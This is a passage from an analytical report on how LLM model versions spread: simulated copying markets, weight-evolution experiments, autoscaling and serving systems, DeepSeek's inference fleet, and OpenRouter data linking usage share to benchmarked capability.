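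Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had users copy each other instead. Each of 512 simulated users chose one of three small commercial models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models had written strategies in advance for three games in which individual and group interests conflict. After each set of games, every user looked at one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and instruction with probability

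1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))

where d is how much better the other user did, on a scale on which 1 is the largest possible gap. The constant β sets the strength of selection. Willis and colleagues used β = 1, which makes selection fairly weak: a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer with the largest possible advantage 73% of the time.

Weak selection can still have a large effect because small advantages compound under this rule. The more users a model has, the more often others meet one of them, as in the replicator equation. Suppose one model's users do better by 0.02 than another's. When users of the two models meet, users of the worse-performing model switch to the better one with probability 50.5%, and users of the better one switch away with probability 49.5%. Ignoring chance and random changes of model, the ratio of the better model's users to the other's grows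 by about 1% per generation, or almost 150-fold over 500 generations. The simulations ran for 2,000 generations.

Which model spread depended on the game and the group size. In groups of 64, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini ended with 87% of users in a game about averting a shared disaster, but only 35% in a game about harvesting a shared resource. When users played the resource game in groups of four, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ended with 84%. The models were the same in every case, so their weights alone did not determine their success. When Willis and colleagues changed β to 0.25 or 4, the final mix of users also changed, but larger groups still tended to leave everyone worse off.

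### Breeding the models themselves

*Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation that, unlike these markets, produces new weight files, by mixing the weights of existing models and altering them at random. A model's chance of becoming a parent is its fitness divided by the total fitness of the population.

The experiments in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* also give fitter parents more offspring, but the offspring inherit a training recipe. The models are tiny transformers, the same general design as commercial language models, trained on code in Lisp, a programming language full of brackets. In the stricter of two experiments, the recipe is a single number, the fraction of the training code that keeps its brackets. A model scores well if it predicts correctly bracketed code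 better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets predicted both about equally well (a score of −0.002). The score was 0.46 with brackets in a tenth of the code and 0.78 with brackets in all of it.

Over 25 generations, the average recipe in the population rose from 0.47 to 0.89. In the second experiment, where some of the training text also had labels marking whether the brackets balanced, it rose from 0.46 to 0.92. In nearly every generation of the stricter experiment, the chosen parents had a higher average than the population they came from (a positive selection differential). More than half of the benefit came from the first tenth of bracketed code, so recipes above 0.47 differed much less in performance than one might expect from the full range of 0 to 0.78, but selection still raised the average.

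*Task Ecologies* also compares selection with the Wright–Fisher sampling law in a population where models with lower prediction error are fitter. The law predicts both the expected change in average error and how much that change should vary by chance. When each generation's deviation from the expected change is divided by the predicted spread, the results should have a root-mean-square value of 1. The actual value was 1.05, and 96% of generations fell inside the range that should contain 95%.

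The match is very close, but the program drew parents according to that law, so the test mostly confirms that the simulation works as intended. The same test would be more informative on records from a real market, where no one programmed the law in.

Operators copy weights exactly, which neither of these breeding programs does. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze points out that a model that copies its own weight file replicates but cannot evolve, because every copy is identical. He then let very small models mutate their weights as they copied them. Each model's weights produced both a program that did the copying and a controller for a simple game of catching falling blocks. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

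The starting model handled 50% of the game's trials correctly, and surviving models averaged only 57–60%. Most random changes that had any effect damaged the copying program. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, but twelve stopped mutating. In each of these, a chance error had disabled the line of code that altered the weights, and the exact copiers took over because none of their offspring were broken. When Hintze gave offspring identical to their parents a fitness of zero, all 80 further populations died out.

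Commercial operators are already in the position that those twelve populations reached, with faithful copies and no variation among them.

### The strength of the copying rule

Together, these experiments are good evidence that tying copying to payoff is enough to change which variants are common, as long as the copies are faithful enough to keep the traits that earned the payoff. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents did not need to be told that they were competing for this to happen. But each experimenter chose how strongly payoff affects copying, and the choices differ enormously.

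Suppose two models score 60% and 50% on the same test. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to score, the better model is 1.2 times as likely to become one. Hintze's fitness formula multiplies fitness by 1.2 for each additional correct trial out of 80, so the better model would have 4.3 times as many offspring. Under Willis and colleagues' rule, if the scores were payoffs, a switch to the better model would be only 1.1 times as likely as a switch away from it. In the arithmetic market, the worse agent would leave no copies while it was outside the top five.

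None of these numbers comes from market data. The simulations also assume that a rule linking copying to performance exists, which is a substantial assumption. The arithmetic market removes an agent as soon as it runs out of money, whereas a company can keep serving an unprofitable model for years. Willis and colleagues note that their users care only about payoff and have no brand loyalty or switching costs. Brand loyalty, switching costs and concerns other than payoff would probably all weaken the link between performance and copying. Simulations would be more useful for predicting the number of served copies if researchers first estimated the strength of the rule from usage records, then calculated how quickly the mix of models should change.

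## Serving systems: how traffic becomes copies in memory

The software that serves commercial models sets the number of copies by autoscaling, a rule that engineers have described in detail, whereas the copying rules in simulations are guesses about how a market works. Autoscaling does not measure the quality of answers, so quality can affect the number of copies only by changing traffic.

### From a request to a served copy

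Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Models, Fast and Slow*, describe SageServe, a system they designed for Microsoft's cloud. When a request arrives, a global router sends it to a region, preferably a nearby one, where the model's copies have enough free memory. A second router then picks the copy with the fewest tokens left to process. The request joins that copy's queue, where chat messages go ahead of work that can wait, such as overnight summaries of documents.

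The copy handles each request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt (*prefill*), then writes the reply one token at a time (*decoding*). A single long prompt can keep a chip's arithmetic units busy during prefill, but decoding leaves them mostly idle unless the copy processes multiple requests together in a batch. At each step, every request in the batch gets one more token, and when one reply ends, another request can take its place.

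Batching greatly increases the amount of text each chip produces. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports tests of this Chinese open-weight model, which has 1.6 trillion weights, using the open-source serving program SGLang. A single conversation with eight chips to itself received up to 271 tokens a second, or 34 per chip. With 32 conversations per chip, on a larger group of chips, each chip produced 703 tokens a second, or 22 per conversation. The batched set-up produced about 20 times as much text per chip, but each user received it at about a twelfth of the speed. An operator that promises fast replies therefore needs more chips, and usually more copies, for the same traffic.

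Memory limits how large a batch can be, because a chip keeps intermediate results for each conversation, called the *KV cache*, which grow with every token. The amount per token varies greatly between models. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 800 kilobytes for LLaMA-13B, an older model with 13 billion weights, and 128 kilobytes for InternLM2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion. At two bytes per weight, the models' weights take up about 26 and 14 gigabytes. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory then has room for about 17 conversations of 4,000 tokens with the first model and about 130 with the second. Real systems fit fewer, because they need some of the memory for other things. If memory is the limit, the older model needs nearly eight times as many copies for the same number of conversations.

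Engineers can spread a copy over several chips by giving each chip a slice of every layer or a few whole layers. Many of the largest models are *mixtures of experts*, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, or experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Engineers can also put different experts on different chips.

A copy can need more than one chip even when its weights fit on one, because conversations also take up memory. In *MOLT*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) served a model whose weights took up 44 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte chip. Under heavy load, the conversations needed another 51 gigabytes, more than the chip had left, so the copy had to be split across two chips.

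Some operators also use separate groups of chips for prefill and decoding. The first group processes the prompt and passes the KV cache to the second, which generates the reply. Each group holds the full model, so each request needs two copies of the weights.

### Adding and removing copies

Autoscaling software needs a rule for when to add or remove copies of a model. The baseline rule that Jaiswal and colleagues tested adds a copy when conversations fill more than 70% of the memory available to them and removes one when they fill less than 30%. It waits at least 15 seconds between changes. Yang and colleagues mention a commercial autoscaler whose default target is 60% use of each GPU, the type of chip that runs most models.

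Operators leave this slack because traffic can rise faster than new copies can start. *BLITZSCALE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a real traffic record in which requests for one model rose fivefold within two seconds. Before a new copy can answer requests, the operator's software has to find free chips, start the serving program and load the weights. Jaiswal and colleagues allow about 10 minutes for this if the weights are in the same region, and two hours if they come from another. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) gives a default start-up time of 8.8 minutes for a model with a trillion weights, of which 8.25 minutes are spent loading the weights.

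Operators can start the serving programs for many models in advance and then pause them, which engineers call sleeping. A sleeping model has no weights on the GPU, but it still takes up memory there. Sun, Wei and Chen (2026) found in *PHOSv1* that 24 sleeping models occupied 27 of a GPU's 80 gigabytes. When sleeping models took up 16 gigabytes, the output of the one active model fell from 747 to 341 tokens a second, because it had less memory for conversations.

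*WarmServe* (Lou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also loads weights early. It predicts the peak load in each five-minute window from the same window on previous days and from its recent prediction errors. On one Microsoft traffic record, its predictions were off by 7.3% on average. The system puts several models' weights on one idle GPU. These copies serve no requests until one of the models gets a burst, when the system keeps that model's weights and discards the others.

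Removing a copy is easier, but operators don't do it immediately. Yang and colleagues report that autoscalers by default keep a copy for another five minutes after a peak. Better forecasts can save much more copy time than those five minutes. Jaiswal and colleagues simulated a busy day of Microsoft's traffic from November 2024. A simple threshold rule used 302 copy-hours of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, while three forecast-based rules used between 227 and 248. The operator could therefore have served the same requests with up to a quarter fewer copies.

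### Copying from a running copy

Several systems now load a new copy directly from one that is already running instead of from storage, because the links between GPUs are much faster than storage. BlitzScale was an early research example. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) describes the method for SGLang, where it cut the loading time of DeepSeek-R1 from several minutes to a few seconds. According to vLLM's *RFork Guide*, the first copy loads from storage and becomes a "seed" for later ones. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* does something similar for large clusters, and Runway's *60x Faster Cold Starts* reports that the AI video company uses it too.

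So some served copies are made from other running copies rather than from a common original. But for copies to compete as organisms do, a version with more running copies would also have to gain new ones faster. *FlashBoot* suggests that it would gain them only slightly faster, if at all.

*FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copied DeepSeek-V4-Pro from one group of GPUs to another in about 0.3 seconds, compared with 45 to 67 seconds for standard loaders reading from the computer's main memory. If eight new copies all read from one running copy, they share its outgoing link, and each receives data at about an eighth of the speed. *FlashBoot* therefore arranged the new copies in a chain, with each one passing the data on while still receiving it, and the whole chain was ready in about 0.32 seconds. Since one running copy can produce eight new ones almost as quickly as one, starting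 with two running copies would save almost no time.

A version with no running copy is at a greater disadvantage, because its first copy may take minutes to load. But this delay is too short to matter in monthly counts, and the autoscaler sets the number of copies to add based on the request load, regardless of where the weights come from.

### The sizing rule

Leaving delays aside, the number of copies an operator needs is roughly:

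copies = peak tokens per second / (target utilisation × tokens per second per copy), rounded up, with a minimum of one

Lou and colleagues use a version of this rule that divides the predicted peak number of simultaneous requests by the largest batch a copy can handle. Jaiswal and colleagues require the combined capacity of a model's copies to cover the highest traffic forecast for the next hour.

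Suppose one copy can process 15,000 tokens a second and the operator aims for 60% utilisation, so it plans for 9,000 tokens a second per copy. A model with peak traffic of 90,000 tokens a second needs 10 copies. A model with peak traffic of 900 tokens a second needs a tenth of a copy, but it still gets a whole one. A 100-to-1 gap in demand therefore becomes a 10-to-1 gap in copies. If the operator keeps at least two copies of every model in case a machine fails, as in the SageServe experiments, the gap falls to 5 to 1.

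If traffic to the busy model doubles, its copies double, but doubling traffic to the other model doesn't change its number of copies. Copy counts can therefore show no sign of selection even when buyers strongly prefer the best model. In the earlier logit example, buyers gave the three models about 5%, 19% and 76% of their traffic, for a traffic-weighted average capability of 0.85. If their combined peak traffic is 100,000 tokens a second, the models need 1, 3 and 9 copies, and the average capability of a served copy is 0.81. With the same shares but a peak of 10,000 tokens a second, each model needs one copy, and the average is 0.50, as it was when the models had equal shares.

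The rule uses peak traffic, whereas usage records normally give totals. Yang and colleagues report that over a week, peak load was 4.1 times the mean in one public traffic record, 1.7 times in Microsoft's record for conversation, and 3.0 times in its record for code. One model could therefore need 2.4 times as many copies at its peak as another with the same weekly total. Autoscaling narrows the difference in the average number of copies, since operators can run fewer copies of the model with sharper peaks the rest of the time.

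### Models that few people use

Alibaba's cloud service offers thousands of models, and most of them get very little traffic. Xiang and colleagues examined 779 models, which together received 167.6 million requests and ran on about 30,000 GPUs. The least popular 94.1% of the models received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of the GPUs. They had about 16 times as many GPUs per request as the popular models.

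Because of the minimum, the number of GPUs varies much less between models than demand does. The 46 popular models averaged about 1,160 times as many requests per model as the others, but only about 74 times as many GPUs. If GPUs grow as a power of requests, these ratios imply an exponent of about 0.6, so a model with ten times the requests would have about four times the GPUs. This estimate is rough because it compares only two groups. The gap in copies is probably smaller than the gap in GPUs, since popular models are often large. One of Alibaba's had 270 billion weights and needed eight GPUs per copy.

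An operator can reduce this waste by letting several models share a GPU. The obvious method is to load a model when a request arrives and unload it after the reply, but replies take too long for this to save much. If each of M models receives λ requests a second at random times, and each request takes T seconds, the average number of models with a request in progress is:

M × (1 − e^(−λT))

In Alibaba's data, a little-used model received a request about every 27 seconds, and each request took about 17 seconds. At those rates, 100 such models together receive fewer than four requests a second, but nearly half of them are busy at any moment, so a GPU can serve only two or three models.

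Aegaeon, a system by Xiang and colleagues, switches models in the middle of replies. In one of their examples, three models take turns on a GPU in 12-second rounds. Each model runs for three seconds and generates 120 tokens for every conversation in its batch, and the switches take the remaining three seconds. If the software shows users 10 tokens a second, the 120 tokens last until the model's next turn, so users don't see a pause.

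When Alibaba adopted Aegaeon for 47 of its models, the number of GPUs needed to serve them fell from 1,192 to 213. The reduction came from the change in software, so anyone estimating copies from traffic alone would have missed it.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *C2CServe* how sporadic the demand for such models is. In three weeks of Alibaba's traffic to 89 models, the median active model was idle in 96% of hours, and 83% of models were active in fewer than a fifth of the hours. A serving system that keeps at least one copy of each model would hold just one copy of the median active model nearly all the time, while a system with a minimum of zero would usually hold none. Luo and colleagues propose keeping the weights in the computer's main memory and streaming them to the GPU as it calculates, so that the GPU can answer requests without ever holding a complete copy.

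In the Microsoft simulations, two small models, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, received so few requests that they stayed at the minimum of two copies per pool all day. When the operator kept separate pools for urgent and non-urgent work, each model had four copies in a region. When it merged the pools, each had two, although demand stayed the same.

### DeepSeek's fleet in February 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek is unusual in having published enough to estimate how many copies it served. Its "DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview", listed in DeepSeek's *open infra index* on GitHub, covers the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. In that period, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture, together used 278 nodes (computers with eight GPUs each) at peak and 226.75 on average. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* reproduces the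 figures, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives the same node counts. At night, when traffic was lower, DeepSeek moved some nodes to research and training.

Both models have 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, plus a shared expert that every token uses. DeepSeek used units of four nodes for prefill and 18 nodes for decoding, and each unit held a full set of experts. The average fleet would have held about 57 full sets if it had consisted entirely of prefill units, or about 13 if it had consisted entirely of decoding units.

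The day's traffic narrows this range. The two models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, or about 7.0 million and 1.9 million a second. At the reported rates of 73,700 tokens read and 14,800 written per second, this takes about 95 nodes for prefill and 131 for decoding. (The reproduced text gives the rates for "each H800", the type of GPU, but they must be per node, because otherwise the two results wouldn't add up to the reported fleet.) On average, DeepSeek ran about 24 prefill units and 7 decoding units, which held 31 full sets of experts across the two models. The statement doesn't show how many belonged to each model.

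Even so, 31 is only one of several possible answers to how many copies DeepSeek served.

| What one counts | Average number for V3 and R1 together |
|---|---|
| Decoding units, each working with several prefill units | 7 |
| Full sets of experts | 31 |
| Copies of an expert that every unit holds twice | 62 |
| Copies of the shared expert and the attention weights | 1,814 |

The fleet could have formed at most seven separate systems able to answer a request from start to finish, since each would need a decoding unit. The count of 62 arises because each unit had room for 32 extra experts per layer, which DeepSeek used to duplicate the busiest experts so that other GPUs would not have to wait for them. The count of 1,814 equals the number of GPUs, because every GPU held its own copy of the shared expert and the attention weights, the part of the model that relates each token to the text before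 it.

vLLM has adopted DeepSeek's method of duplicating experts, and can revise its choice at regular intervals as traffic changes. Demand can therefore affect how often parts of a weight file are copied, as well as the whole file. If users switch to tasks that rely on different experts, those experts may gain copies while the total number of full sets stays the same.

Other designs make copies even harder to count. In BlitzScale, a new copy starts computing with the layers it has received while the rest are still on their way. *CoCoScale* (Wu et al., 2026) also scales models layer by layer. LMSYS's weight cache lets several serving programs on one GPU share one set of weights, so counting running programs would overstate the number of copies.

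The number of copies needed also depends on how many GPUs each copy is spread over. In LMSYS's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a copy spread over 16 GPUs had room for 32 conversations of a million tokens each, while a copy spread over 32 GPUs had room for 128. An operator with 128 such conversations could therefore run four copies on 64 GPUs or one copy on 32.

### Traffic as a stand-in for copies

The number of copies of a single busy model version follows its traffic closely over weeks or months, as long as the operator keeps the same software and hardware and has enough chips to expand. Traffic can change within minutes without a matching change in copies, because loading a copy takes time and operators keep spare capacity.

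Comparisons between versions are less reliable. LMSYS measured 703 tokens a second per GPU when conversations contained about 4,000 tokens, but 177 when they contained a million. A version that people use for very long documents may need four times as many GPUs as one with equal traffic from short chats. Throughput also depends on hardware and software. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per node on a different type of GPU, about 50% more than DeepSeek's own average, although its test prompts were fairly short. Input tokens are an especially imprecise measure because operators can reuse stored results when a prompt begins with text they have already processed. DeepSeek did this for 56% of its input tokens.

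Traffic indicates almost nothing about how many copies of a little-used version exist, except that there may be one or two. Traffic shares therefore make copies look more unevenly distributed across versions than they are. If more capable versions are also more popular, traffic shares also overstate selection for capability.

How much this matters depends on what is measured. At Alibaba, the unpopular models received 1.35% of the requests but used 17.7% of the GPUs, a difference of about 16 percentage points. If the popular models were, on average, one standard deviation more capable than the rest, average capability would be only 0.16 standard deviations lower when weighted by GPUs than when weighted by requests. Traffic would estimate that average tolerably well, but it would understate the hardware used for each unpopular model by a factor of 13.

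## Marketplace records: how far usage follows capability

OpenRouter resells access to hundreds of AI models. A customer, usually an app developer, names a model in each request, and OpenRouter passes the request to a company that hosts that model. The customer pays the host's listed price plus a fee of about 5%. OpenRouter also publishes how many tokens each model processes, and these counts are the best public source on whether more capable versions get more traffic.

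### What OpenRouter records and whom it misses

For each request, OpenRouter logs the time, the model, the host, the delay, the length of the prompt and reply in tokens, and whether the model called an outside tool. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses these logs. Its researchers did not see the text of any prompt or reply. To find out what people use models for, OpenRouter runs a classifier on the first 1,000 characters of about one prompt in 400. The prompts come from customers who have agreed to this in return for a discount.

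The platform grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion a week by October 2026, but it is still a small part of the market. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that it carried about 2% of the world's tokens in the spring of 2026. It then handled about 100 trillion tokens a month, while Google alone reported 3.2 quadrillion.

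OpenRouter's records leave out people who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps and large companies that have negotiated contracts with a developer or cloud provider. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRouter's customers as disproportionately young, startup-like firms that build apps. Microsoft's comparable service processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, more than twice what OpenRouter handled in the first half of that year.

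Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter's data representative because the platform has millions of users and more than half of its usage comes from outside the United States. That geographic spread doesn't show that its customers resemble other kinds of buyers, such as a bank with a three-year contract. Lisk (2026), who studied substitution between models on the platform, limits the conclusions to OpenRouter's own market, where switching is technically easy. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's buyers as the most sensitive to price and capability of any in the market.

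Some customers missing from OpenRouter's records probably switch to new models faster than OpenRouter's customers, and others more slowly. A company like OpenAI usually changes the default model in its own app on the day it releases a new one, so the old version may lose traffic faster there than on OpenRouter. A large business that has tested its software with one version will switch more slowly. In both cases, the effect of capability on traffic depends on decisions that OpenRouter's records do not cover.

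OpenRouter does not run copies of the models itself. The hosts do, and they decide how many to run based on the combined traffic from all their customers. A version that loses half of its OpenRouter traffic may therefore lose far fewer than half of its copies.

### A weekly record of every version

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt OpenRouter's history from 437 snapshots of its rankings in the Internet Archive, and used the company's data feed for the last 22 weeks. The resulting dataset covers 358 model versions from 41 developers over 138 weeks, from February 2024 to October 2026. It gives the tokens processed and the listed price for each version in each week, and therefore the revenue. In the median week, the ten highest-earning versions accounted for 88% of revenue.

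Measuring capability was harder. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes an overall index of model quality, but it has changed the index so often that the same models' scores fell by 12% to 44% (at the median) from one revision to the next. Zhang and colleagues went back to the individual test results and fitted them all at once with a method from educational testing called item-response theory. In simplified form, the score of a version on a benchmark is:

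score = a + d × k + noise

Here k is the version's capability, which is fixed and is the same for every benchmark, while each benchmark has its own constants a and d. A large d means that the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones well, and a benchmark that every good model passes gets less weight at the top of the scale. Models scored on both old and new benchmarks make it possible to compare the two. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in May 2024 was scored on 17 benchmark series between 2024 and 2026.

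On this scale, that version of GPT-4o is at zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of capability across all priced models. A typical version's capability is uncertain by about 0.12 units, and the best available version improved by about one unit a year.

### The capability coefficient

The equation that Zhang and colleagues estimated is the logit model of buyers' choices in logarithms, with extra terms for other things that might affect usage:

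ln sᵢₜ − ln s₀ₜ = θkᵢ − λ ln pᵢₜ + controls + developer effect + week effect + error

On the left, sᵢₜ is version i's share of tokens in week t, and s₀ₜ is the share of everything outside the panel of paid versions, such as free tiers and small models that nobody has benchmarked. The controls are the version's speed, how much text it can take in at once, whether it is a reasoning model and whether its weights are open. The developer effect removes whatever a developer's versions have in common, such as a famous name, and the week effect removes whatever affected the whole market that week. The remaining comparison is mostly between versions from the same developer, for example whether Google's more capable versions have larger shares in a given week than their prices and other features would suggest.

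More capable versions get a much larger share of usage. Using 11,004 weekly observations of 261 versions, Zhang and colleagues estimate the capability coefficient, θ, at 2.74 (standard error 0.37). An increase of one standard deviation in capability therefore multiplies a version's share by e^2.74, or about 15, if price and the other features stay the same. The 95% confidence interval for this multiplier is wide, from about 7 to about 32.

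Versions that compete closely usually differ in capability by much less than one standard deviation. Among the five best-selling versions each week since May 2025, the standard deviation of capability was 0.28 units. A gap of that size roughly doubles a version's share. A gap of 0.1 units, which is within the measurement error for a typical version, raises the share by about a third.

A reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, had about a seventh of the share of an ordinary model with the same capability and price per token. Zhang and colleagues think this is because reasoning models use more tokens for the same task, so each task costs more.

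### What else the coefficient might measure

Benchmarks miss much of what customers care about, such as whether a model is reliable over a long task or handles outside tools well. If versions with better scores also tend to be better in these ways, θ will include the effect of both. Zhang and colleagues ran several checks for this.

| Check | Capability coefficient |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.74 |
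| Separate effect for each developer in each quarter | 2.88 |
| Capability from knowledge tests only | 2.48 |
| Capability from agent tests only | 2.00 |
| All tests, with agent tests used to correct for measurement error | 3.07 |

The second row removes the effect of anything that changes over time for a whole developer, such as a growing reputation or better programming tools. The coefficient barely moves, so a developer's general popularity does not explain it. The coefficient is lower when capability is measured with knowledge or agent tests alone, but using fewer tests makes the measure noisier, which pulls the coefficient towards zero. The last row corrects for this noise, and its coefficient is about 8% higher than the uncorrected one for the same versions.

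They also replaced their scale with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which another organisation builds from different benchmarks. For the 93 versions that both scales cover, the coefficient was 2.05 with Epoch's index and 1.85 with theirs. The two figures are close, which suggests that the choice of scale has little effect, but both are well below 2.74, so the estimate depends considerably on which versions are included.

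Adding controls for speed, context length and the other observed features raised the coefficient slightly, from 2.57 to 2.69 in the simpler form of the regression. If controlling for unobserved features would have a similar effect, leaving them out has not inflated θ. That assumption is least convincing for qualities like reliability that developers improve alongside benchmark scores.

Even with these checks, the estimate is observational, because nobody assigned capability to versions at random. The main equation also has no term for a version's age. Within one developer's range, the more capable version is usually also the newer one, which gets the launch publicity, the developer's recommendation and a place at the top of the menu in coding tools. These advantages make capability look more important than it is, and the developer effect cannot remove them because they differ between one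 developer's versions. But a new version also starts with no customers and takes weeks to win them, which makes capability look less important than it is. It isn't clear which error is larger.

The coefficient in the simpler regression also fell, from 3.19 in the period up to May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it fell because coding agents came to dominate traffic and their operators chose among a few leading versions that differed little in capability.

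### How fast a version loses its share

Zhang and colleagues measured how fast versions lose share by following 62 *frontier* versions, those in the top tenth for capability in the week they entered the market. They began measuring four weeks after entry to exclude the period when customers first install a new model.

The median frontier version had lost half of its revenue share after twelve weeks and three quarters after twenty weeks. After a year, it had about 4% left. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose to 18% of paid revenue, then fell in steps to less than 1% a year after its launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose price never changed, held more than 80% in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that within four weeks of the release of its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

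Buyers take time to react because they have to test a new version on their own work before they trust it. To measure the delay, Zhang and colleagues regressed each version's log share on its log share the week before, along with price and other terms. The coefficient on the previous week's share was 0.88, so about 12% of the remaining adjustment takes place each week. Half of the full response to a change in the market takes place within five and a half weeks.

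This figure also limits γ, the monthly feedback from popularity to further popularity, which is 1 under the replicator equation. The weekly coefficient of 0.88 is equivalent to about 0.57 a month and, with a standard error of 0.02, is six standard errors below 1. The regression cannot separate the effect of slow switching from that of popularity attracting more customers, for instance through OpenRouter's rankings, which Demirer and colleagues call influential. But the two effects together are too weak to keep a lead growing for more than a few months.

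The capability coefficient (θ) also predicts the rate of decline, through the Red Queen formula θ(1 − s)g. With θ at 2.74, yearly growth in rivals' capability (g) at 1.03 and an average share (s) of 1.6%, the predicted loss is 2.78 log points a year, or 94% of the share. (A log point is a change of 1 in the natural logarithm, so a fall of one log point leaves 37% of the original value.) Frontier versions actually lost 2.56 log points, or 92%, to other products in their first year.

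The agreement is impressive because the measured figure uses neither θ nor g, but it does not show what θ consists of. If customers choose newer versions partly because they are more reliable, or simply because they are new, that advantage will both raise θ and speed up the decline of older versions.

### Who takes the lost share

Competitors release new versions too often for a before-and-after comparison of a version's share to isolate the effect of one release. Over its life, each of four leading versions faced between 48 and 74 releases of comparable or better models by other developers, more than one every two weeks. An older version's log share fell by 0.26 on average in the four weeks after such a release, and by 0.24 in the few four-week periods with no comparable release nearby.

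Zhang and colleagues therefore tallied which products gained share each week. They assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices kept the same appeal to buyers, so any share this group lost was due to better alternatives. If the group loses 5% of its share in a week and another version loses 7%, the method attributes roughly 5 of the 7 points to better alternatives and the other 2 to the version itself becoming less appealing. It then divides the 5 points among the products that gained share.

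Newer versions from other developers accounted for 84% of the share lost by the 28 frontier versions still on sale a year after entry. The developer's own newer versions accounted for between 10% and 14%. When Zhang and colleagues allowed versions from the same developer to be closer substitutes, the developer's own versions accounted for about a third of the loss and rivals' versions for 79%. These figures can total more than 100% because the older version may itself gain appeal. Price cuts on older versions accounted for almost none of the loss.

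These percentages are uncertain. Resampling the versions gives a range of 63% to 112% for the share of the decline due to rivals. The share also depends on how old the versions in the comparison group are. With a minimum age between 12 and 45 weeks, rivals account for 76% to 90% of the decline. With a minimum age of a year, they account for only 53%, and the version's own loss of appeal accounts for nearly half. Zhang and colleagues prefer the younger groups because few versions are a year old, and there are none in the panel's first year. An old version can also lose appeal without any change to its weights, for example if hosts drop it or its developer announces a retirement date. Leaving such versions out of the comparison group lowered the rivals' share only slightly, to 81%.

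Among comparable releases, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between how capable a new rival was and how much usage it took from an incumbent over eight weeks. This fits badly with the explanation that buyers leave for better models, since a very capable rival should then take more than a mediocre one. The researchers attribute the result to overlap, because an eight-week period contains three comparable releases on average and their effects are hard to separate. That is plausible, but it means the evidence that usage follows capability comes from comparing versions on sale at the same time and from adding up gains, not from the effects of individual releases.

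Almost all of the share that a frontier version loses goes to newer versions, and only about 2% goes to older ones. Most of the change in the market over a year therefore comes from versions that entered during that year, which the covariance in the Price equation leaves out. Over a single month, more of the change would count as selection, because versions released a few weeks earlier are still gaining customers.

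### Three releases in early 2025

Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter traffic around the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usage of the new models rose quickly and settled within weeks, but the releases differed considerably in whether they took traffic from existing models or brought in new traffic. Demirer and colleagues later extended this work to more releases, comparing daily token counts for about 20 days before and after each.

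When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as many tokens as the new version gained. The release barely affected usage of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that was not at the frontier, had gained its traffic three weeks earlier without visibly reducing usage of other models, and total tokens on the platform grew with it. Usage of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose gradually while usage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's V3 levelled off, with no sudden change on the release date.

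Judging by the Claude release, a developer's own successor takes nearly everything, whereas in the accounts of Zhang and colleagues it takes a third at most. Timing explains part of the difference. If only about a third of buyers' response arrives in three weeks, a 20-day window will miss most of the slower movement to competitors. Customers moving from one Claude model to the next could switch much faster than average, because the price was nearly the same and their software already worked with Anthropic's. The Claude case is also extreme because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had so much of the market that its successor had few customers to win elsewhere.

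The cases of market expansion show that a model's share can fall without its use falling. When Gemini 2.0 Flash brought in new traffic, every other model's share fell, even if those models' customers sent as many requests as before. A host would then have had no reason to remove copies of them. But a release study cannot show how much of the new traffic would have come without the release, and OpenRouter was growing fast at the time.

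### Differences between uses

A slight improvement in a model's programming can save a customer hours of debugging, while a slight improvement in its trivia saves very little. Zhang and colleagues estimated a separate capability coefficient for each of OpenRouter's twelve categories of use and measured how fast frontier versions lost their share of each category. The table shows nine of the categories.

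| Use | Part of classified tokens | Half-life of a version's share | Capability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 3.0 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks | 2.1 |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 1.7 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 2.2 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 2.2 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks | 1.5 |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decay | 1.8 |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 1.6 |
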